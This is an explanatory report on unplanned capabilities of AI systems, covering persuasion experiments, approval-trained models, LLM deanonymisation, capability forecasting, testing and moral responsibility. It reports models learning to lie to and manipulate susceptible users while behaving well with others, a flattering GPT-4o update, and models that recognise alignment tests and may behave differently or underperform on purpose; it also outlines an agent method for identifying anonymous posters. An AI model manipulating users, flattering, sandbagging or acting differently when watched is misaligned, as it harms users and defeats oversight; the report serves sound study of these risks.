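| Choosing replies with a program trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing | 1.59 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their later training. According to the formula, getting the same improvement from size alone would take about 160 times as much computing. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it made the model more persuasive on purpose or as a side effect of improving something else.

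The second row of the table shows deliberate training. The researchers trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 replies and the program picked one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive model without a leading developer's help.

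The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their replies. Each extra claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. Models that made more claims were also less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive.

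A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36–42% of the original shift in opinion. That is a substantial lasting effect for one short conversation, but the researchers had paid the participants. Few people may want to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy outside a survey.

### Competing with skilled humans

The same research programme later compared AI with human persuaders. The humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI models were commercial ones such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, instructed to persuade people by giving them information.

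| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

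The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its persuasiveness therefore depended heavily on its speed and broad knowledge, which developers had worked on for ordinary reasons.

In a final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This makes it harder to dismiss the opinion results as participants giving the answers they thought researchers wanted. But all the conversations took place in writing, so the canvassers couldn't use their voices or facial expressions as they would on a doorstep.

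### Training on approval

In these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade people. A model can also learn to influence people when its developers only want them to be satisfied, much as a recommender can when its developers want clicks.

In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and co-workers trained language models to get good ratings from users simulated by another language model. These users asked for things like advice, emotional support and help with bookings. Some of the models began to lie or encourage harmful habits when this improved their ratings. One told a fictional recovering addict that he needed a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

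The models learned to manipulate susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of the total, and behaved properly with the others. The users' messages showed who was susceptible, so the models could adapt their replies to each group. Somebody checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem, since at least 98 in 100 would look fine.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender also inferred a user's politics before choosing what to show. Neither simulation can show how many real people would reward manipulation.

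OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened another reward that had limited flattery.

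The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update. OpenAI had wanted to please users but measured this too crudely, and the flattery was an unplanned result. Facebook's 2018 points system had a similar flaw, but OpenAI reversed its change much faster than Facebook did.

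### Identifying people from what they write

Kosinski and colleagues needed data from thousands of volunteers to learn which Likes went with which traits. A language model is trained on text about many places, jobs and habits, so it can often make such inferences without further training. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave models Reddit comments and asked for details such as the writer's location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", for example, probably drives in Melbourne, where the manoeuvre is common.

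Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, then tried to identify people by name. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The researchers gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web and asked it who the person was.

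The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. It could decline to answer when it was unsure. Each search cost between $1 and $4. The researchers had not trained the agent for this, and they say the capability "comes for free" with a good general-purpose model.

People who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide, so most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify. In a smaller but more realistic test, Lermen and colleagues tried the agent on 33 of the interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They judged that it had identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, though they could not confirm every match.

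They also built a more controlled system to compare with Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix data. It extracts clues from someone's posts, searches a large set of profiles for similar people, reasons about the best candidates and rates its own confidence. They tuned each method so that 99% of the matches it gave were correct. An adapted version of the Netflix method matched 0.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, and the new system matched 45.1%. Without the reasoning step, the new system matched only 4.4%, so most of its success came from reasoning, a general skill that developers had improved for other purposes.

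In most of these tests, everyone had a profile to find. An investigator on the open web would not have that assurance, and it makes a large difference to how far the names can be trusted. In the Hacker News test, the agent gave a wrong name for 7.4% of the people. Suppose someone runs it on 1,000 accounts, only 100 of which belong to people with a findable profile, and both rates stay the same:

$$\frac{100 \times 0.67}{100 \times 0.67 + 1{,}000 \times 0.074} \approx 0.48$$

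About half the names would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the errors, as it does with predictions from Likes, but a stalker or an angry crowd might not bother with one.

### Comparing models with search and feeds

Language models, like search engines, depend on data that people produced for other purposes, because people wrote most of the text for other people to read. Training a language model on people's approval also closely resembles training a recommender system on engagement.

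Language models are much more general, however. Flu Trends took Google's engineers about a year to build and could only estimate flu. A user can get a language model to guess a stranger's home town, argue about immigration or look for a flaw in a program just by changing the prompt.

Language models also differ in who can use the capability. Google and Facebook kept most of their data to themselves, so few outsiders could use it. A developer that releases a language model gives every customer access to the model's skills, except the ones it manages to block. If the developer publishes the model's weights, people can retrain the model to remove those blocks.

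New capabilities have also arrived faster. Facebook had used the Like button for four years before outsiders showed how much it revealed. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model's security skills six weeks later. This difference is partly because Anthropic was routinely testing its models for security skills, while Facebook had no public programme for testing what Likes could reveal.

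Developers can test for such skills before release because a model can attempt a task on an isolated computer, without any users. Anthropic's tests led it to restrict Mythos Preview to selected partners. But a test has to be hard enough to measure the skill. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that when Anthropic announced the model, no public test of exploit writing was difficult enough. Better ones appeared over the following weeks.

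Testing for influence on people is harder. Before release, a developer can pay volunteers to talk to the model and measure how far one conversation moves their opinions. But to learn what happens to someone who talks to the same model every day for a year, the developer has to study users after release, as Facebook did with its feed.

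## How well can unplanned AI capabilities be forecast?

Researchers can forecast roughly how well the next language models will predict text, and sometimes when a particular ability will arrive. They have no proven method for predicting abilities that nobody has thought of yet, and foreseeing most of the capabilities of search engines and social networks would have required one. Developers can instead look for such abilities by testing models widely and watching how people use them, but they will still miss some.

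### Three kinds of forecast

A forecast about an AI model can concern its inputs and pretraining loss, the date when a named ability will arrive, or abilities that nobody has named. Forecasts about older systems divide in the same way:

| Type of forecast | Search engines | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and loss | How many pages the web will have | How low the next model's loss will be |
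| Date of a named ability | When a small company can afford to index everything Americans write | When a model will finish a simulated attack on a network |
| Unnamed abilities | That search logs can track flu | That a model trained on reviews will learn to detect praise |

Brin and Page correctly predicted the number of web pages, but this didn't help anyone foresee Flu Trends. Knowing how many queries people will send doesn't show what an analyst could learn from them. When Facebook added the Like button, it would have been much more useful to predict that Likes could reveal people's sexuality than to predict the year when this would happen.

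Forecasts of inputs such as computing power have the firmest basis. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have also been fairly regular.

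Forecasts of AI abilities have a much shorter record. Sarma and colleagues say that too few have reached their target dates to check whether events forecast as 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The forecasts also change a lot. In a large survey of AI experts, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before.

### Forecasting pretraining loss

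In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

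Loss is an average of negative logarithms, so it can be converted back into a probability:

$$e^{-0.99} \approx 0.37 \qquad e^{-0.76} \approx 0.47$$

GPT-3.5 typically gave a probability of 37% to the next piece of text in a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and the later model gave it 47%. Neither model had trained on the sample.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a 2026 post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

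The forecast depends heavily on which of these two trends is used. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the recent rate, or around three years at the earlier one.

The recent rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up by applying two years of research at once, which would make part of the fall a one-off. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code was small.

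Knowing how much computing went into each model would help in choosing between these explanations. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a chart of loss against computing, which would help separate the effects of better training methods from those of larger training runs.

### What loss leaves out

A good forecast of loss can still be a poor forecast of what a model will be able to do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, says that loss is useful for predicting a model's strength after pretraining. But it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the losses of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

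| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored below o1 and o3. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning.

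Loss would have been a particularly bad guide between 2023 and 2025. Mowshowitz notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Progress in general capability sped up over much of that period. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so someone who predicted a 10-point rise over two years from the old trend would have seen a rise of about 19.

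When Epoch AI compared four measures of AI capability, it found that progress had sped up on three. Progress stayed steady on the fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress happens without any change in loss. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a given loss rose 52% as fast as the best such models improved overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov warns that the leading companies' unpublished models may behave differently. If they are similar, a forecaster who knew the loss of every future model would still miss about half of the progress.

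Pachocki didn't name the capabilities he expected at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, so his forecast is hard to score. Almost any impressive result at that level could count as a success. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied to OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Why smooth progress can look abrupt

An ability can improve steadily for years and still seem to arrive suddenly. This happens when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result, as in the 20-step attack described earlier. With 50 steps, the effect is stronger:

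$$0.90^{50} \approx 0.005 \qquad 0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

Raising the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing the task from 0.5% to 60%. The next table shows what happens if each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last:

| Model | Errors per step | Chance of finishing all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 8% |
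| 4 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 53% |

The first two models would both seem useless, although the second makes half as many errors. Even with 100 attempts, the second model would have a 60% chance of failing every time. The ability would therefore seem to appear between the second and third models.

A forecaster can avoid this surprise by measuring the error rate of each step, or by allowing enough attempts for rare successes to show up. The second model would succeed about once in 200 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6's rare successes at writing Firefox exploits were a warning of this kind.

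The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't fix them. Models that check their own work can recover from some errors, so their success rates may rise earlier and less steeply. But a user who needs a finished program gets little benefit from a model that does 45 of 50 steps correctly, so the sudden change in usefulness is real. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as improving incrementally "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, links the recent sense of sudden progress to greater reliability and fewer errors per step.

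### The emergent-abilities debate

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues popularised the term "emergent abilities". They plotted accuracy against model size for several model families, including GPT-3 and PaLM, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). On some tasks the models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Many people took this as evidence that nobody could forecast what larger models would do, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

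Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument. A score that counts only exactly correct answers can jump even while the probability the model assigns to each part of the correct answer rises smoothly. For example, a model that gets each digit of a sum's five-digit answer right 60% of the time will get the whole answer right only about 8% of the time.

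Later researchers found several ways to forecast such abilities from smaller models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes 2024 work in which researchers tracked abilities against pretraining loss instead of model size, and found that many appeared once loss fell below a threshold. Another group developed a test called PassUntil, which can measure very low success rates. In a third project, researchers used small models to choose between 25 collections of training text. Smooth measures made results on five common tests more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the computing needed for the target model.

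Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted test scores directly from the amount of computing. Their approach uses a power law for the logarithm of accuracy, which can be written as:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

*Q* is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and *C* is the computing used to train it. Researchers find *A* and *α* by fitting the formula to smaller models. If a model gets 20% of questions right and each tenfold increase in computing halves the left-hand side, the formula predicts 45%, 67% and 82% for models trained with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much computing. Krajewski and colleagues found that the formula worked on several popular tests when they kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed.

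But the choice of scoring method can't explain every jump. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switched abruptly between ways of generalising during training, even when the researchers measured the probabilities of right and wrong answers. Performance on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable over the same period, so the switches were not just general noise.

These jumps happened while a single model was training, whereas Wei's group compared finished models of different sizes. The evidence supports Schaeffer and co-workers on many of the jumps between model sizes, and also shows that some abilities form quickly during training. In both lines of research, the researchers had already chosen which ability to measure.

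### Warning signs during training

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested whether signals inside a model could give advance warning of an ability. Howe scored each method on how early it raised an alarm and how often it raised false alarms, in runs where the ability never appeared. The false alarm rate matters because a method that always raised the alarm would never miss an ability.

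Howe began with 466 small training runs that involved arithmetic or handwritten digits. In these runs, a model can memorise its training examples and only much later learn a rule that works on new ones, which is called grokking. A method for predicting this had to keep its false-alarm rate to 5% or less. On the digit runs, the best combination of signals gave a median warning of 10,400 training steps, or 60% of the delay before the model learned the rule.

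Howe also trained 118 small language models to test warnings of a simple copying ability. If a sequence such as "red, seven" has appeared earlier in a text, a model with this ability can see "red" again and predict "seven". Before it can do this, it usually develops a component that attends to the previous word. Several methods failed in one or other set of experiments:

| Method | How it failed |
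|---|---|
| Overall size of the model's weights | Gave a median warning of zero steps after changes to the training method |
| Best combination of signals | Failed after the same changes |
| Thresholds set on one task | Did not work on the other task |
| Every method tried on the arithmetic runs | Could not keep false alarms to 5% |
| A detector that needed no labelled examples | Seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, then raised false alarms on new runs |
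| Training loss, for copying | Gave only 50 steps of warning |
| The previous-word component alone, for copying | Raised false alarms in all 10 runs of a test designed to fool it |

The detector that needed no labelled examples had been responding more to Howe's changes to the training than to the approaching ability. The previous-word component gave false alarms when Howe designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous word was useful for something else. Combining the component with early signs of copying removed the false alarms.

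Across 30 models with the same settings, the previous-word component gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training needed. But the gap more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. A proportional rule worked better:

$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{warning}}$$

If the warning comes at step 5,000, the ability should appear around step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. In a final test with a new learning rate, all five models gained the ability within the predicted range.

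The corrected method raised no false alarms in 33 runs where Howe had made copying impossible. That is encouraging, but a method that raises false alarms 9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 33 runs.

This is good evidence that researchers can forecast a specific ability in small models when they know what precedes it. But nobody knows of such a precursor for most worrying abilities in large models. A leading developer also usually trains its largest model only once, so it has no similar runs on which to calibrate an alarm. And researchers can't use the method to forecast an ability they haven't chosen to watch for.

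### The security trend

Security is a useful test of forecasting for large models because researchers had been tracking it for years. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index and drew a straight line through the best scores since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

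A company that had planned its defences around the trend would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026. Mythos Preview arrived in April. The company would have been right to expect such a model, whatever the origin of its skill, but would have had seven months less to prepare than it expected. Epoch AI drew the trend line after the model's release, so the seven-month gap is an estimate of how far progress departed from the trend, not the error of a published forecast.

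Even measuring the jump was difficult. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked similar at first, partly because both scored near the maximum on older tests and partly because some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The difference became clear when researchers released harder tests.

The index also mostly measures how well models exploit flaws. To measure how well they find flaws, Epoch AI counted the serious flaws reported by 21 organisations, because it had no test that was still hard enough. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

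### What the historical record leaves out

The cases from search engines and social networks can't show how often a new system develops an important unplanned capability. They became well known because somebody found something surprising, so they leave out services that produced no surprises and services that nobody examined.

Counting only successes can also mislead when we judge a model's skill. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9%, or about 6% if only complete solutions count (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Nobody has a similar count of all attempts for web services.

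Suppose that 200 large web services started between 1998 and 2010, and that 12 of them are famous for an unplanned capability. Someone who reads only about those 12 might conclude that it happens every time. Dividing by all 200 gives 6%, but that is only a minimum. If researchers had looked closely at just 40 services, including the famous 12, any of the other 160 might have an undiscovered capability:

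$$\frac{12}{200} = 6\% \qquad \frac{12 + 160}{200} = 86\%$$

To narrow this range, researchers could examine a random sample of 30 of the 160. If they found a capability in 3 of them, they would estimate that about 16 of the 160 had one, bringing the total to 28 services, or 14%. With such a small sample, the true figure could still be anywhere from about 8% to 27%.

A fair sample would include every service that met a rule chosen in advance, such as reaching a million users, whether or not it survived. Researchers would look equally hard at each service for the same kinds of capability. The sample would also need to include language models that developers trained but did not release. Companies would have to cooperate, because they can keep a capability secret, as Google could when it was working on inferring private facts from searches. The public record leaves out capabilities that companies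 keep secret, and it makes surprises seem more typical than they are because they get more attention.

Hindsight creates a related problem with warnings. Someone who knows that search rankings can shift votes will read Brin and Page's remarks on hidden commercial bias as a warning about elections. To judge how useful warnings were, researchers would also have to collect the ones that came to nothing. Suppose that critics had warned about 9 of the 12 famous capabilities, but had issued 150 warnings altogether:

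$$\frac{9}{12} = 75\% \qquad \frac{9}{150} = 6\%$$

In hindsight, critics would seem to have foreseen three quarters of the surprises, but a manager reading their warnings as they came in would have found that 94% were wrong. Howe's runs in which copying could not develop were a way to measure such false warnings, but the history of web services has no equivalent.

The historical cases are good evidence that unplanned capabilities can be powerful and can go unnoticed for years. They also suggest where to look for new ones, such as in by-product data and in systems trained to please people. But they give almost no support for putting a number, such as 50%, on the chance that the next model will have a dangerous unplanned capability.

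### Open-ended testing

Developers can use open-ended testing to look for abilities that nobody can name in advance, by giving a model a wide range of tasks and seeing what it does. METR's *Notes* describes two sessions in which a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to rebuild the video games *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*. Long tasks like these can reveal skills, and combinations of skills, that a list of short questions would miss.

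Finding a rare ability takes many tests. If one task in 1,000 would reveal it, a developer needs about 3,000 randomly chosen tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one such task. The tester also has to recognise the ability when it appears. Somebody who had never heard of a hook turn, a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, might not notice that a model had used a mention of one to work out where a writer lived.

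Developers also have to act on results that don't fit a standard measure. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the company failed to act on those doubts.

Another limitation is that models may behave differently when they are being tested. METR also describes a November 2026 study of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake. A model that recognises an alignment test could behave better than it otherwise would. This is less of a problem for capability tests, unless a model deliberately does badly on them.

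### Tests after release

Testing should continue after release, because tests become less useful over time and people find new ways to use a model. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often become too easy within two years, and that some of their questions leak into training data. They recommend tests with new questions every month, secret question sets, and funding for testers outside AI companies.

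Later tests can also correct an exaggerated result. Recent AI agents wrote code changes that passed the automatic checks of a popular programming test, but according to METR, the software projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of those changes.

For the older systems, tests after launch would probably have been more useful than forecasts. Once people had made enough Likes, Facebook could have recruited volunteers and tested what their Likes revealed, using much the same statistical methods as Kosinski and colleagues. It could then have made Likes private by default years earlier. But tests after release come too late to prevent the first misuse, and a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

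### Watching how people use a system

Users try far more things than testers can. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 would reveal a new ability. A set of 1,000 test conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including such a conversation, while a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 1,000 of them daily.

The difficulty is finding them. If an automatic monitor catches 80% of these conversations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it will produce about 800 correct flags and 10,000 wrong ones:

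$$\frac{800}{800 + 10{,}000} \approx 7\%$$

Staff would have to read about 13 flagged conversations to find one that mattered. The builders of such a monitor also need some idea of what to look for, so it will work best on variations of known abilities. To find something entirely new, staff might have to group similar conversations and examine the unusual groups. Usage records also don't cover what people do with a model on their own computers.

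Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators at once and updating them often, because an annual review could be too slow. Usage records could supply some of these indicators. In one METR project, for example, a researcher studied how much a coding agent increased the productivity of METR's technical staff, using 5,305 records of their sessions with it.

Watching users this way requires a developer to keep and analyse their conversations. These can describe illnesses, money problems and family arguments, often in more detail than the searches in AOL's log. A company that stores the conversations to look for unplanned capabilities would also collect by-product data that it could later use to profile users.

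## Who is responsible for a capability that no one intended?

People can deserve blame for a capability they did not intend if they had some control over its effects and knew, or should have known, about them. The builders of a search engine or feed may have a good excuse at launch, because they can't foresee everything their system will make possible. That excuse weakens once they have evidence of an effect, and the people who can change the system then bear the most responsibility. Two well-known arguments that nobody is responsible in such cases have serious weaknesses.

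### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's mistake seems to excuse him, but it would not if he had ignored a warning sign above the button or thrown away the staff booklet unread. He would then be to blame for not knowing, and most philosophers think blameworthy ignorance is at best a partial excuse.

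Philosophers disagree about whether a person must have foreseen a harm to be responsible for it, or only been able to foresee it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a teacher who doesn't prepare for a class and then gives a student a wrong answer. Even if it never occurred to her that she might mislead anyone, she seems to be at fault, because she could easily have seen the risk.

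She also didn't need to predict the student's question. Many philosophers think it is enough to foresee the general kind of harm. By this standard, people at Facebook in 2009 only needed to foresee that a lasting record of people's tastes might reveal things they had not chosen to share, not that a Like for curly fries would help predict intelligence. But the kind of harm can't be too general. Anyone who builds anything can foresee that something bad might come of it, so a standard that loose would make builders responsible for every harm that resulted.

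Some philosophers defend a much stricter standard, using this argument:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. People can't simply choose what to believe, so they can be to blame for ignorance only because of something they did or failed to do earlier, such as leaving a booklet unread.
3. They are to blame for that earlier failure only if they knew at the time that it was wrong, or were to blame for not knowing.
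4. So all blame must lead back to a moment when someone consciously did what they believed was wrong.

Such moments are rare and hard to prove, so the argument would excuse most of the people we now blame. An engineer who never thought of checking what Likes revealed would be innocent, however easy the check was. Critics reply that a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy seems at fault even though she never decided to take a risk. They add that the strict standard would let people avoid blame by not thinking about whether they were doing wrong. The problem is especially serious in companies, because managers can influence which questions their staff investigate.

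### Many hands

In a large organisation, it can be hard to find anyone who had enough control or knowledge. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. It can be set out as an argument:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.
2. In a large organisation, many people make small contributions. Each can say that they knew only part of what was going on, that others had limited their choices, or that somebody else would have done the same job.
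3. So no individual meets the conditions for the whole outcome.
4. So nobody is responsible for it.

Thompson, a political theorist, rejects both this conclusion and the usual ways of avoiding it, which are to blame the people at the top or to blame everyone. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the excuses one by one.

If "someone else would have done it" excuses one person, it excuses the others too, and nobody is to blame. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had nothing else been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a new ranking rule goes live if any one of three managers approves it, and all three do. No single approval was necessary, but each would have been if the other two managers had refused, so all three helped cause the launch.

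Executives may also be responsible for mistakes they didn't know about, if mistakes of that kind were likely. When staff are under pressure to finish quickly, their boss should expect some of them to neglect safety. Officials who say they "had no choice" usually mean that they disliked the choices they had. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who is caught in a storm but can still choose between throwing his cargo overboard and losing the ship.

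Responsibility is easier to assign when the outcome is described precisely. For example, it may be easy to find out who weakened a particular safeguard, even though nobody will find the one person who made a country more divided.

These replies identify people who are partly responsible, but Thompson accepts that their individual faults may add up to much less than the harm. We could also hold the organisation responsible, since it can pay compensation and change its practices. Thompson points out that we can fine a company without settling whether it is a moral agent. But the fine will affect individual members, and some of them will have to change the practices, so we still need to know who did what.

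Another option is to arrange decisions so that one person is always responsible. But Naumov and Tao (2025) proved in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* that, when everyone has full information, the only procedures that guarantee an individually responsible person for every outcome are what they call "elected dictatorships". Ordinary voting doesn't guarantee this, because if a committee of five votes unanimously for a launch, no member could have stopped it by voting the other way.

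Thompson's proposal is less drastic. He wants organisations to appoint people to look for flaws in how the organisation works and get them corrected, so that everyone knows in advance whom to blame if this doesn't happen. These overseers should be independent and know the organisation well, but these requirements can conflict because people often learn how a company really works from friends inside it.

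### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that some machines leave nobody to blame, even if only one person made them. With ordinary products, we usually know whom to blame. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this breaks down when machines learn:

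1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. Some machines keep changing their own rules in response to what they encounter in use.
3. The makers and operators of such a machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So it is not fair to hold anyone responsible for what it does there.

One of his examples is an elevator system that learns from the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The system learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this delay.

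The argument fits a feed algorithm that keeps learning from clicks, but not search logs or Likes, which do nothing until someone analyses them. Google's engineers, for example, chose to build Flu Trends from search logs. A language model whose weights stay fixed after release falls in between, because it no longer learns from its users but its developer still can't predict everything it will do.

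Matthias mentions an obvious reply in a footnote, that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling such an elevator without proper warnings. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can predict that it might knock over a child, even if she can't predict which one, and she chose to let it go. Matthias treats this as a separate issue and says that there may have been no safer system to choose. That could be true of elevators in a very tall building, but a social network can usually offer a chronological feed.

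*Closing the Responsibility Gap*, a 2025 paper, develops this reply. When nobody seems to be responsible for a bad outcome, it would assign responsibility mainly to those who chose to give up control and expected to benefit personally. This fits a company that lets an algorithm choose posts because it earns more that way. But expecting a benefit seems a doubtful condition for blame, since a volunteer could release the same algorithm just as carelessly without expecting to gain anything.

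*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage that results from treating AI systems as partial agents. On this view, an optimising system cannot bear responsibility, so all of it stays with people. Designers answer for the system's structure, deployers for the setting and targets they give it, and operators for checking its results. This division of duties is sensible, but it doesn't refute Matthias, because even if a machine can't be to blame, it doesn't follow that some person is.

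*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap is not a new problem. Depending on what kind of agency AI systems have, it is either a case of "many hands", where many people contribute to an outcome, or a question about whether groups can be responsible. The first description seems right for most feeds, which depend on many people's decisions about data, targets and testing. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. However, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for AI agents could become so diffuse that it has little force.

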